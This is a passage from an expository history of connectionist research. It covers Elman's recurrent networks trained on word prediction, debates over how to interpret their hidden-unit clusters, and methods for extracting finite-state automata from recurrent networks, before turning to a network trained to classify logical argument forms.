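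Fodor and Lepore's remaining argument repeated Fodor's earlier demand that constituents stay the same from one whole to another. On this view, *brown* must have the same meaning in *brown dog* and *brown cat*, not just a similar one. NETtalk was poorly suited to test this. It handled each window position separately, kept no record of the letters before it, and produced one sound at a time, so it never had to combine the categories in its tree into a larger representation.

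## Clusters of nouns and verbs in Elman's word-prediction networks

A network that processes sentences needs a record of the words it has already received. A window like NETtalk's supplies some context, but its length is fixed, and the same sequence becomes a different input when it shifts position within the window. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave the example of two rows of nine units, 011100000 and 000111000. People see one pattern in two places, but the rows share only one active unit, so a network has to learn separately that they belong together. Instead of a window, Elman used the network's previous activity as its memory. He trained such networks to predict the next word of a text, then looked in their hidden units for grammatical categories that he had not put into the inputs or targets.

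### Prediction with a memory

His design, the simple recurrent network, adds a layer of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every word, each context unit copies the activity of its hidden unit. When the next word arrives, the hidden units receive input from two sources:

net input = (input weights × current word) + (context weights × previous hidden activity) + bias

Back-propagation adjusts both sets of weights, while the copying connections stay fixed at 1. Since the previous hidden activity depended on the activity before it, traces of a word can persist for many steps. The task needs no teacher, because the target is the next word in the text.

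In one small test, Elman gave a network with two hidden units a stream of 3,000 bits. Every third bit was the exclusive or of the two before it, and the others were random. After 600 passes, the average error dropped at every third bit, as if the network had learned which bits were predictable. But its individual outputs showed that it applied exclusive or at every step, even when the next bit was random. This was not apparent from the average error, and averages raise a similar problem in his analysis of words.

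### Twenty-nine words

For the main simulation, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. It filled in templates such as "human noun, destroying verb, breakable noun", which can yield *woman smash plate*. The sentences formed a continuous text of about 27,500 words, with no breaks between them.

The input layer had 31 units, one for each word and two spare, and each word turned on only its own unit. Any two words were therefore equally far apart, and the code did not mark *woman* as a noun or make it more similar to *man* than to *smash*. The output layer used the same code. The network had 150 hidden units between these two layers, with 150 context units attached.

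Nobody could predict this text exactly, because several words can follow any beginning of a sentence. An ideal network would activate each possible next word in proportion to its probability. After six passes through the text, the network's error against the actual next words was 0.88, compared with 1 for a network that turns all its outputs off. Elman therefore also counted how often each word followed each beginning of a sentence and compared these frequencies with the outputs. The error was then only 0.053, and the average cosine between the outputs and the frequencies, which is 1 when their proportions match exactly, was 0.916.

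He then ran the text through the network again without further training, recorded the hidden activity at every word, and averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words. Hierarchical cluster analysis of the averages produced a tree with two main branches, nouns and verbs. The verbs divided into those that require an object, those that allow one and those that never take one. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food formed separate groups.

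The network had information only about which words occur near which others, so the cluster labels suggest more knowledge than it could have had. The cluster labeled "large animals" includes the dragon and the monster, but the network received no information about size. In Elman's templates, these nouns are the only subjects of sentences about eating people, and the only nonhuman subjects of sentences about smashing things. Elman acknowledged that nothing connected the network's categories to the world, and his colleague Jay McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

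### What averaging conceals

A footnote in the paper credits another researcher, Tony Plate, with warning that words of the same category may have similar average hidden activity even if the network has learned nothing. Hidden activity depends strongly on the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words.

In a simplified example, a text alternates between two nouns, *boy* and *girl*, and two verbs, *see* and *chase*, in every combination. Each hidden vector in an untrained network is the sum of a random code of length 1 for the current word and another of length 0.5 for the preceding word, with all the codes at right angles to one another. The average vectors for *boy* and *girl* contain the same mixture of preceding verbs, so they differ only in the current word and are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The average vectors for *boy* and *see* differ in both the current word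 and the preceding words, and are 1.50 apart. A cluster analysis would therefore separate nouns from verbs before any training.

Plate's remedy was to cluster individual occurrences of words. In the simplified case, *boy* after *see* is 1.41 from *girl* after *see*, but 1.58 from both *girl* after *chase* and every occurrence of a verb. The noun branch disappears under complete linkage, which uses the largest distance between groups, but remains under average linkage because some pairs of nouns still share a preceding verb.

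Elman ran this check on all of the more than 27,000 vectors. The tree was too large to print, but he reported that it had the same branches as the tree of averages and that no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch. Each word's vectors were therefore not widely scattered around their average. It is less certain that training produced the noun and verb branches, because shared contexts can also affect the vectors for individual occurrences. As with NETtalk, the direct comparison would have been with an untrained network, but Elman did not report one.

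The unaveraged vectors also contained structure that the averages had removed. No two occurrences of *boy* produced the same vector. With some exceptions, those at the start of a sentence clustered together, as did those at the end, which were grouped by the words before them. The occurrences of *girl* were arranged similarly. Elman concluded that the network distinguished individual uses of a word while keeping them recognisable as the same word. A symbolic program would do this by attaching an index to each use. The single point labelled *boy* in the published tree is therefore an artefact of the averaging. The network never produces that vector, only a family of similar ones, much as Smolensky expected of the pattern for *coffee*.

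Elman's test with an invented word shows how much context contributes. In a new set of 10,000 sentences, he replaced *man* with *zog*, whose input code the network had never received. Without further training, the averaged vector for *zog* took *man*'s former place among the human nouns. Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its position in a sentence.

The input unit for *zog* was off throughout training, so its weights kept their random starting values and carried no learned information. The word's place among the human nouns in the tree must have come from the words before it. This supports Elman's claim that the trained network encodes what kind of word is likely to come next. It also means that a word's place in the tree is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about that word.

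### Sentences with relative clauses

Being a noun is a fixed property of a word, but being the subject depends on the sentence. *Window* is the subject of "the window broke" and the object of "the boy broke the window". Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, therefore moved on to sentences whose structure a list of word classes cannot capture, such as:

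*boys who Mary chases feed cats*

The vocabulary consisted of eight common nouns, two names, twelve verb forms, *who* and a full stop. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, and some verbs required an object while others allowed or excluded one. In the example, *feed* has to agree with *boys*, four words earlier, although the singular *Mary* is closer. *Chases* normally needs an object after it, but here its object, *boys*, comes before it.

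The network had 26 input and 26 output units, again with one unit per word and a few spare. A preprint of Elman's paper gives the layer sizes, in order, as 26, 10, 70, 10 and 26. The two 10-unit layers compressed the word codes, and the 70-unit layer was the main hidden layer, with 70 context units attached.

In pilot runs, the network failed when it received the full range of sentences from the start, so Elman trained it in four stages. Each stage used 10,000 sentences, presented five times. The proportion of sentences with relative clauses was zero in the first stage, then rose to 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent. On new sentences with the same mix as the final stage, the average cosine between the outputs and the true probabilities was 0.852.

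The predictions for the example followed the grammar. After *boys who Mary*, the outputs favoured verbs that take an object, because *boys* had no role in the clause yet. After *boys who Mary chases*, they favoured a plural verb. A network that had learned only which words tend to be neighbours would have predicted a noun there, as in *Mary chases cats*. The 70 hidden units must have retained the information that the subject was plural through the relative clause, because the last input, *chases*, doesn't supply it.

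### Paths along the principal components

Elman used principal component analysis instead of a cluster tree, because a tree shows which states are similar but not how the network moves from one to the next. He plotted the hidden vector's position along chosen components after each word, so that every sentence became a path. For example, he compared *boy who boys chase chases boy* with its plural counterpart, *boys who boys chase chase boy*, neither of which had occurred in training.

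The second component separated the paths for *boy* and *boys*. They started at different heights, stayed apart during the identical words *who boys chase*, and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer affects any prediction.

Components 1 and 11 showed the depth of embedding in sentences such as *boy who chases boy chases boy*. The main clause traced a path from its subject at the lower left, up and further left to its verb, then across to its object near the upper middle. The relative clause traced a path of the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and closer to the noun it modified. When Elman added a second relative clause inside the first, the path shifted again. Other components showed other distinctions, including one between nouns and verbs.

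The evidence is stronger for number than for depth. The network's correct predictions prove that its hidden vector contains the number of the subject, and the plot shows one direction that encodes it. For depth, Elman chose two of 70 components. There are 2,415 possible pairs, and a search through that many plots may turn up a suggestive pattern by chance. However, he reported that the pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form. It also became unreliable after about three levels of embedding, and predictions got worse in sentences where agreement depends on the level. But he did not test whether changing the activity along these components would change the predictions.

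Elman observed that the hidden vectors differed between the two relative clauses in *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, even though the correct predictions are the same in both and the task did not require the network to tell them apart. A distinction visible in the hidden units may therefore play no part in the task. Networks trained on finite-state grammars similarly retained unnecessary information.

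### The contrast with a stack

A conventional program would handle these sentences with a pushdown stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. When it reads *boys*, it stores a note that a plural subject still needs its verb. When it reads *who*, it places a new note on top for the relative clause. Once the clause is complete, it removes that note and finds the original one underneath. The notes don't affect one another, and the program can keep adding them until its memory is full.

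Elman's network has no separate store of this kind. The same 70 numbers encode the current word, the number of the subject and the depth of the clause, and each new word changes all of them together. Its capacity therefore has no sharp limit, and earlier information gradually becomes less reliable as clauses accumulate. This loss harmed its predictions more when a relative clause interrupted the main clause than when each clause followed the last. People also struggle with interrupted sentences, such as "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". Elman noted that people find "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded" easier because the meanings of the words help. His network had no access to meaning, so it could not show that effect.

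For Elman, the most important difference between symbols and his network's internal states was sensitivity to context. A stored symbol is the same wherever it occurs, so a symbolic system can express general rules easily but needs extra mechanisms to handle context. The states of Elman's network always depend on context, and the network generalises by responding to abstract kinds of context, such as "after a plural subject and a finished clause". He compared words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. Once the lock is open, the numbers have had their effect but are not physically inside it. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a constituent to be present whenever the whole is present, so whether such a state has constituents at all became a central question in the later debate.

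### Categories in the statistics of the text

In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Nick Chater and Peter Conkey of the University of Edinburgh asked how much of the tree of nouns and verbs came from the network. They trained a network with 150 hidden units on text from Elman's earlier, simpler grammar. Its predictions were less accurate than those of Elman's network, with an error of 0.2 instead of 0.05, and the tree of averaged vectors separated nouns from verbs poorly. They suggested that their input code, which used one unit per word, might be the cause, but Elman's paper describes the same kind of code, so the difference remains unexplained. The categories became much clearer when they grouped the hidden vectors by the next word instead of the current one.

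They then calculated, without using the network, how likely every other word in the text was to follow each word, and clustered these lists of probabilities. The resulting tree was very similar to the one they had obtained by averaging hidden vectors for each current word.

A text of four sentences shows why this works: *boy sees girl*, *girl sees boy*, *boy chases girl* and *girl chases boy*. Within a sentence, *boy* is followed by *sees* half the time and by *chases* the other half, and the same is true of *girl*. Each verb is followed equally often by *boy* and by *girl*. The two nouns therefore have identical lists of next-word probabilities, as do the two verbs, while every noun is at a distance of 1 from every verb. Cluster analysis of the lists groups the nouns together and the verbs together.

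Chater and Conkey concluded that the hidden units reflect the statistics of the text quite directly. If a simple count of neighbouring words gives the same branches, the branches are no evidence that the network has discovered anything more abstract. Rosenberg's table of letter frequencies had raised a similar doubt about NETtalk's vowels. The match between the two trees doesn't show that the categories are absent from the network, however. Elman himself had written that they could come only from the way words occur together, since the input codes contained nothing else.

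The best reply comes from Elman's 1991 network. A table of which words follow each word has only one entry for *chases*, but the next word should be a noun after *Mary chases* and a plural verb after *boys who Mary chases*. A larger table could list every sentence beginning that occurred in the training text, but it would have no entries for new ones, and Elman's network made good predictions for new sentences. Chater and Conkey compared the hidden units with statistics only for the simple grammar. A more elaborate statistic might also reproduce some of the later results, but counts of neighbouring words cannot.

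Another experiment by Chater and Conkey suggests how the network could carry the number of a subject across a clause. In Elman's procedure, the error signal travels back through only one copy of the hidden layer, so training does not directly reinforce storing information that will be needed several words later. Chater and Conkey trained networks in this way to repeat a stream of random bits after a delay, but the networks managed only short delays, and only with relatively many hidden units. Elman's grammar makes the task easier because the stored information is often useful in the meantime. After *boys who*, the next word may be a verb that agrees with *boys*, as in *boys who chase Mary*. Retaining the plural therefore helps the network predict the next word, and some of that information can persist even if the next word is *Mary*.

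### Words outside the training range

*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the psychologist Gary Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, reports that Elman's 1990 paper was the most cited work in psycholinguistics between 1990 and 1994. The chapter also quotes Paul Churchland, who saw Elman's work as a striking demonstration and judged the contest between grammatical rules and networks to be "now an even one".

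Marcus disagreed, observing that people extend a general pattern to any item. For example, someone who hears the unfamiliar name *Dweezil* as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as an object. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that neither simple recurrent networks nor ordinary three-layer networks can learn to do this when the new item lies outside what he called the training space. He claimed that training on examples would not produce weights that give the right answers, but he did not deny that such weights exist.

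A later chapter, *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003), illustrated the problem with strings of four digits. Suppose the training examples pair each of 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 with itself. Asked what goes with 1111, people answer 1111. Some networks answer 1110, which fits the examples equally well because the last digit is 0 in all of them.

This follows from the training rule. The fourth input unit is always off, so its outgoing weights never change. The fourth output unit always has a target of 0, so every adjustment to its incoming weights pushes it toward 0. The other output units learn to copy their inputs through their own weights, which do not affect the fourth unit. A program with the instruction "output = x" avoids this problem because x is a variable that can take any value.

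In Elman's networks, each word has its own input and output unit, so a word that never occurs in training is in the same position as the fourth digit. The hidden units responded to *zog*, one such word, much as they did to *man*, but the network had no means of predicting it. If *zog* used one of the spare units, which seems likely, its output unit had a target of 0 at every step of training. The cluster tree does not show this because it records only the hidden activity that follows a word when it appears as input.

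Marcus also had evidence from infants. He and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllable sequences with a fixed pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. The infants then looked longer when new syllables broke the pattern, as in *wo fe fe*, than when they followed it, as in *wo fe wo*. Marcus took this as a sign that people can apply a pattern to new items from an early age. He thought the solution was a network that implements operations on variables, which would be a form of symbol manipulation.

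In his 1998 reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman distinguished between an input with entirely new features and a familiar word in a new position. He accepted that networks fail on entirely new features but did not consider this a defect. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, and people cannot see infrared light. The infants in Marcus's experiment had already heard a great deal of speech, so the new syllables consisted of familiar sounds. Elman had also deliberately made the task hard by using one unit per word. When he repeated his 1990 simulation with random patterns spread over several units, the clusters were similar.

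Elman considered familiar words in new positions the more important case, and he tested it with a new grammar. He chose 1,000 sentences in which *boy* occurred as a subject but never as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network predicted other human nouns after *the girl talks to*, but only weakly predicted *boy*. After 10,000 steps, it predicted *boy* as well. *Boy* had appeared in many of the same contexts as *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*, for example as the subject of *eat* and *give*, so its hidden vectors had become similar to theirs. The network then applied what it had learned about their use as objects to *boy*.

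Elman also trained 22 networks for the same number of steps on texts of 20 to 5,000 sentences. The networks trained on larger texts learned the grammar better, although they processed each sentence fewer times. They also did better on six words that occurred equally often in all the texts, so the gain must have come partly from what the networks learned about other words.

These results show that the clusters affect behaviour, which the trees alone could not establish. They only partly answer Marcus, because *boy* had been a target at the start of sentences, so the network had already been trained to activate its output unit there. The output unit for a word that has never been a target has had no such training, and Elman did not claim that his networks could predict such a word.

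The network also lost this generalisation when Elman continued training it on the same sentences, and it stopped predicting *boy* as an object. He considered this an advantage, because some gaps in a language are real. English speakers say "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and a learner who never hears the second sentence has to conclude eventually that it is wrong. This is a reasonable account of verbs like *disappear*, but it works badly for names. People will accept a name as an object however often they have heard it as a subject. In Elman's network, every sentence with a different noun as the object makes the name a little less likely there, so whether the network generalises depends on when training stops.

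## Machine states in networks trained on artificial grammars

Elman wrote a grammar whose relative clauses could nest to any depth, so no finite list of internal states covers all its sentences. Simpler artificial grammars, called finite-state grammars, consist of a fixed number of nodes joined by labelled arrows. Each has a single smallest machine that accepts its strings and rejects all others, which gives researchers an exact symbolic description to compare with the hidden units of a network trained on that grammar.

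### The Reber grammar and one of its strings

The psychologist Arthur Reber used a small grammar of this kind in experiments on human learning. It has five letters and six nodes.

| Node | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T leads to node 1, P to node 2 |
| 1 | S leads back to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T leads back to node 2, V to node 4 |
| 3 | X leads to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P leads to node 3, V to node 5 |
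| 5 | none; the string ends |

The route through nodes 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 produces the string TXXVV. Because nodes 1 and 2 have loops, the number of possible strings is infinite.

Every letter appears on two arrows, so a letter alone does not determine what may follow it. After the first X in TXXVV, the next letter may be X or S, and after the second it may be T or V. The grammar's finite-state automaton distinguishes these cases by storing its current node. That node and the next letter determine the next node, so the automaton needs no other record of the past.

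### A recogniser with three hidden units

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next letter of strings from this grammar. Their smallest network had three hidden units and received 60,000 random strings averaging seven letters. The two continuations at each node were equally likely, so the best possible prediction is about 0.5 for each legal letter. The first steps of TXXVV produced the following activity.

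| Input | Node reached | Hidden units | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| start signal | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| X | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| X | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

Two situations can require different internal states even when the correct prediction is the same in both. Nodes 1 and 3 allow the same two letters, but an X leads from node 1 to node 3 and from node 3 to node 2, so the network has to represent the two nodes differently. Its third hidden unit has an activity of 0.28 at one node and 0.93 at the other. Some three-unit networks with other starting weights or training strings had almost identical activity at both nodes and could not distinguish the first X from the second.

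The researchers counted a letter as predicted if its output unit's activation exceeded 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted each letter in turn. The network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted only the 260 that happened to be grammatical. The random test is easier than its size suggests. Only two of the six possible symbols are legal at each of the first two steps, so eight in nine random strings break the grammar by the second letter. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, a shorter report on the same work by Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, describes a harder test. On grammatical strings of more than 100 letters, the network predicted every legal letter and no others at each step.

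Cluster analysis grouped the activation vectors by node, regardless of the current letter. For example, all the vectors for node 5 fell into one cluster, although some followed a V and others an S. The researchers clustered individual occurrences, so averaging cannot have produced the groups.

They also clustered the vectors of a network before training, a comparison that is missing for NETtalk and for Elman's networks. They used a reduced grammar with twelve strings. The untrained network's vectors formed one cluster for each letter. After 100 passes through the strings, letters with similar successors had moved together. By about 700 passes, the two occurrences of S had separated, and the second had joined the second V, which also ends the string. Training had therefore produced the grouping by predicted successors.

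### Traces of the path

Within each node's cluster, the vectors formed subgroups according to the route taken to the node. At node 5, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups. T, TS and TSS all lead to node 1, but each left the three hidden units in a slightly different state. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues therefore drew the network's true behaviour with three states, 1, 1′ and 1″, where the grammar has one node. A network with 15 hidden units passed the same recognition test, but only nodes 4 and 5 still had a single cluster each, while the vectors for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the preceding arrow.

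Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, attributed this extra information to the recurrent connections. The context units always carry some trace of earlier activity, so the clusters for single letters were subdivided by path even before training. The learning rule does not produce this information, since keeping it does not reduce errors. With only three hidden units, training has to suppress most of the trace so that the units can encode the node.

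Strictly, then, the network is not the automaton, which is in the same state every time it reaches node 1. The two are equivalent in a weaker sense if states 1, 1′ and 1″ count as copies of one state. Automata theory allows this when no possible continuation would distinguish them, and the tests on this task found no difference.

The network can use these differences, however, if a task requires them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, it predicted P at 0.54 and V at 0.48. After TSSSXXV, it predicted V at 0.97 and P at only 0.02, because a P would have made the string nine letters long. One extra S near the beginning changed the prediction several letters later. An automaton can also respect the limit, but it needs additional states to track length. The network developed the distinctions from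 small differences in its vectors. Of its 165 predictions on new strings, ten included a wrong letter and ten others missed a legal one. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues named such networks "graded state machines" because their states can be nearly the same and still differ in ways that later processing can use.

The result partly supports each side of the debate about symbols. The hidden vectors matched the automaton only approximately, as Smolensky would have expected, while the network's decisions matched it exactly on every string tested. But an automaton is not a classical architecture in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because its states have no parts (node 3, for example, does not contain node 1). The clusters are therefore at most evidence of recurring discrete states.

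Every such network is also an automaton in a sense too weak to be interesting. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that a recurrent network with D units, each stored with k bits, is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Three units stored with 32 bits each give 2^96 states, or about 8 × 10^28. The claim that a machine with only six states describes the network is much stronger and needs evidence.

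### Extracting a machine

A researcher who already knows the grammar can recognise its nodes in a cluster tree. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead built the machine from the hidden activity by a mechanical procedure. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s, and one of the hidden units had to be on at the end if the string belonged to the grammar and off if it did not. The networks were "second-order", which means that each weight applies to the product of a hidden unit's activity and an input:

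net input of unit i = sum over all j and k of (weightᵢⱼₖ × hidden activityⱼ × inputₖ)

Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect selects its own set of weights.

To extract a machine, the analyst first divides the range of every hidden unit into q equal parts, which cuts the activity space of N hidden units into q^N cells. The analyst then starts the network in its initial state, presents each symbol and notes which cell the new vector falls into. Every cell reached becomes a state of the machine, and every move between cells becomes a transition. When no new cells appear, a standard minimisation algorithm merges all states that no further input could distinguish, leaving the smallest equivalent machine.

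A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the procedure. Suppose its activity s starts at 0 and should end above 0.5 if the string contains an odd number of 1s. The following rules achieve this:

after a 0: new s = sigmoid(10s − 5)

after a 1: new s = sigmoid(5 − 10s)

If the activity range is divided into two cells, "low" and "high", the network starts in the low cell. From the start, an input of 0 gives an activity of 0.007 (low) and an input of 1 gives 0.993 (high). From 0.993, a 0 leaves the activity at 0.993 and a 1 returns it to 0.007. No other cells appear, so the extracted machine is complete.

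| State | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low (even number of 1s) | low | high |
| high (odd number of 1s) | high | low |

With 200 cells, the starting value of 0 and the later value of 0.007 fall into different cells, so the machine has three states. Minimisation merges the two low states because they give the same answer and lead to the same states.

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tried the procedure on a grammar they had not seen. A program generated a random ten-state machine and supplied 1,000 classified strings. Three of four networks, with six or ten hidden units, learned the strings. The researchers extracted machines using several values of q. Most differed from one another and had more than 100 states, but one ten-state machine appeared four times, in two different networks. They chose it as their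 guess before looking at the original, and the two matched.

The extracted machine made no errors, whereas the networks misclassified up to about one per cent of the 65,535 strings of length 15 or less. Giles and colleagues regarded this as an advantage of extraction, and it is one when the aim is to find an unknown grammar. But a machine cannot be an exact description of a network if it correctly classifies strings that the network misclassifies.

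The one-unit example shows how such a gap can arise. Reducing the 10 and 5 in its rules to 3 and 1.5 weakens the weights, but extraction with two cells still returns the same perfect machine. The network's activity is now 0.18 or 0.82 after one symbol, 0.41 or 0.59 after five, and 0.499 or 0.501 after twenty. Its two states therefore become almost impossible to tell apart, although the extracted machine works on strings of any length. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed the poor performance of trained networks on long strings to this kind of instability, to which both the sigmoid and the recurrent connections contribute.

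### Kolen's objection

Different values of q produced many different machines, which suggests a more general problem that Kolen stated most forcefully in *Fool's Gold*. In automata theory, two conditions of a system are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction groups vectors into one state because they are close together, but nearby vectors may not lead to the same future outputs.

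In one of Kolen's examples, a system repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x) and outputs A if the result is below 0.5 and B if it is above. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give identical outputs for seven steps, but at the eighth step the first gives A and the second B. Smaller cells delay such a split but do not prevent it. Kolen also showed this sensitivity to starting values in a network with three state units. A thousand starting vectors within a radius of 0.01 lay on both sides of the output boundary by the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region occupied by the network's activity. A machine built from cells would then appear to change state at random, although the network is deterministic.

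The choice of cells can even change the kind of machine the analyst finds. Kolen described an observer who records at regular intervals whether a point on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. At any given speed, the runs of "right" and the runs of "left" that follow them are the same length to within one. A grammar that covers all speeds has to match counts of any size, which no finite-state grammar can do. If the observer records left, centre or right instead, the sequences require a still more powerful type of grammar. The wheel is the same in both cases, and Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" determines which machine it seems to be.

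The same objection applies to the weak version of the one-unit network. An analyst who divides the unit's activity range into two cells gets a machine that counts correctly forever, but one who uses five cells and treats any activity between 0.2 and 0.8 as undecided gets a machine that loses count one symbol after the first 1.

Kolen's examples prove that extraction can mislead, but not how often it does. His network had small whole-number weights and received no input, and the wheel is not a network. A trained recogniser also divides its vectors into those for which it accepts the string and those for which it rejects it, so the analyst does not have to invent that division.

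Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, started from that division. Their method splits a region only when the same symbol sends different vectors in that region to different regions. They proved that if the splitting ends, the resulting machine describes the network exactly. If the network is not equivalent to any finite automaton, the splitting should continue until it reaches the calculation's resolution limit. They therefore ran the method on a coarse grid and a fine one and compared the sizes of the resulting machines. The networks had two hidden units and learned from seven small sets of strings, known as the Tomita languages, which are still a common benchmark.

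| Tomita set | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest machine for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, when first learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, when first learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

For sets 2, 3 and 7, the machine still grew with the resolution after 10,000 passes of training, even though the networks classified all their training strings correctly. Kolen's objection applies fully to these networks. For sets 1, 4 and 6, the trained networks eventually gave the same small machine at both resolutions, so the result did not depend on the grid. In the network for set 4, this change happened between one pass and the next, when the weights moved a total distance of only 0.004.

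Visible clusters were a poor predictor of these results. The vectors of the network for set 5 looked scattered, but the finer grid produced a machine with seven states.

### States that stay apart on long strings

In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found clear clusters in every second-order network they trained, but in 14 of 15 networks the clusters merged when the test strings were much longer than the training strings. To prevent this, they rounded the activity that the network fed back to itself to either 0.2 or 0.8. Rounding only after training reduced accuracy on one training set from 100 to 85 per cent, so they rounded during training too. Hidden activity then took only a few exact values, so the states could not drift however long the string was. One network had six such states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four-state machine. Das and Mozer,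 with a similar aim, designed a network that groups its own states during training and treats any departure from a discrete state as noise.

Kolen replied that a network with rounded feedback forms clusters only in the way that any digital circuit does. The reply is fair as far as the symbol question goes, because the network's designers had required its states to be discrete.

Networks without rounding provide better evidence. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) describes ordinary recurrent networks that were trained on short strings and often classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols without error. It reports that with enough training a network can become a true automaton, because its activity develops attractors, patterns to which nearby activity returns. The strong version of the one-unit network has such attractors.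 If a disturbance moves its activity from 0.007 to 0.1, the next input of 0 brings the activity back to 0.018, and another 0 brings it to 0.008. The error shrinks at each step, whereas in Kolen's examples errors grow.

Casey (1996) showed in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that any recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its activity space to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. According to Blair and Pollack's summary of the result, if the network does so robustly, the procedure of Giles and colleagues will find the machine once the cells are small enough. The computation in such a network would fail without these states, so they are more than labels that an analyst has attached to clusters. Casey's theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a network, and training failed to do so in three of Blair and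 Pollack's seven cases.

Researchers still extract automata from recurrent networks, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) again uses the Tomita languages as a test. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata without a grid. It starts with a separate state for every input sequence and merges two states when the network produces the same activation vector from both, whichever symbol comes next. This merging rule is close to the definition of a state that Kolen criticized earlier methods for ignoring.

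## Activation bands and logical rules in the logic network

Researchers who extracted automata from recurrent networks could often compare the result with a grammar they already knew. Most connectionist models of the mind could not be checked this way, and few modellers tried to work out how their trained networks produced their answers. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. A network that reads words aloud as well as people do explains little about reading if nobody knows how it does it. Dawson (2018), in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, describes this as Bonini's paradox, in which a simulation is as hard to understand as the thing it simulates.

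One reply was that critics were looking for the theory in the wrong place. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, answered a later version of the complaint by pointing out that scientists, not models, put forward theories. On this view, a connectionist theory is stated in terms of general properties of networks, not single units and connections. For example, David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the design of a network that reproduced the reading errors of patients with deep dyslexia. The errors persisted through most of the changes, and the versions all had stable patterns for familiar word meanings. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the need for analysis, since Plaut and Shallice had to study their networks to find that property.

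A group at the University of Alberta accepted McCloskey's complaint and looked for a type of network that would be easier to interpret. Dawson and Medler (*Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, 1996) cite it as a motive for this research. The group's best-known result concerned logic, where symbolic programs had been strongest. Berkeley, Dawson, Medler and colleagues (*Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, 1995) trained a network to classify simple arguments and reported that they could interpret almost all of the activity in its hidden units.

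### Twelve forms of argument

The arguments came from an earlier experiment, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe in the second edition of *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002). Bechtel had taught logic and noticed that students did not seem to learn it by adding rules to a mental list. Many failed to recognise their errors even when they saw the correct answers, and some changed correct answers to wrong ones. Struggling students copied out templates of the argument forms and compared each new problem with them. This looked more like learning to recognise patterns, which networks do well.

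Each argument has two premises and a conclusion. The first premise joins two statements, *p* and *q*, with one of three connectives, and the second premise affirms or denies one of those statements. The cells of the table give the conclusion.

| First premise | Second premise: p | Second premise: q | Second premise: not p | Second premise: not q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If p then q | q (valid) | p (invalid) | not q (invalid) | not p (valid) |
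| p or q | not q (invalid) | not p (invalid) | q (valid) | p (valid) |
| Not both p and q | not q (valid) | not p (valid) | q (invalid) | p (invalid) |

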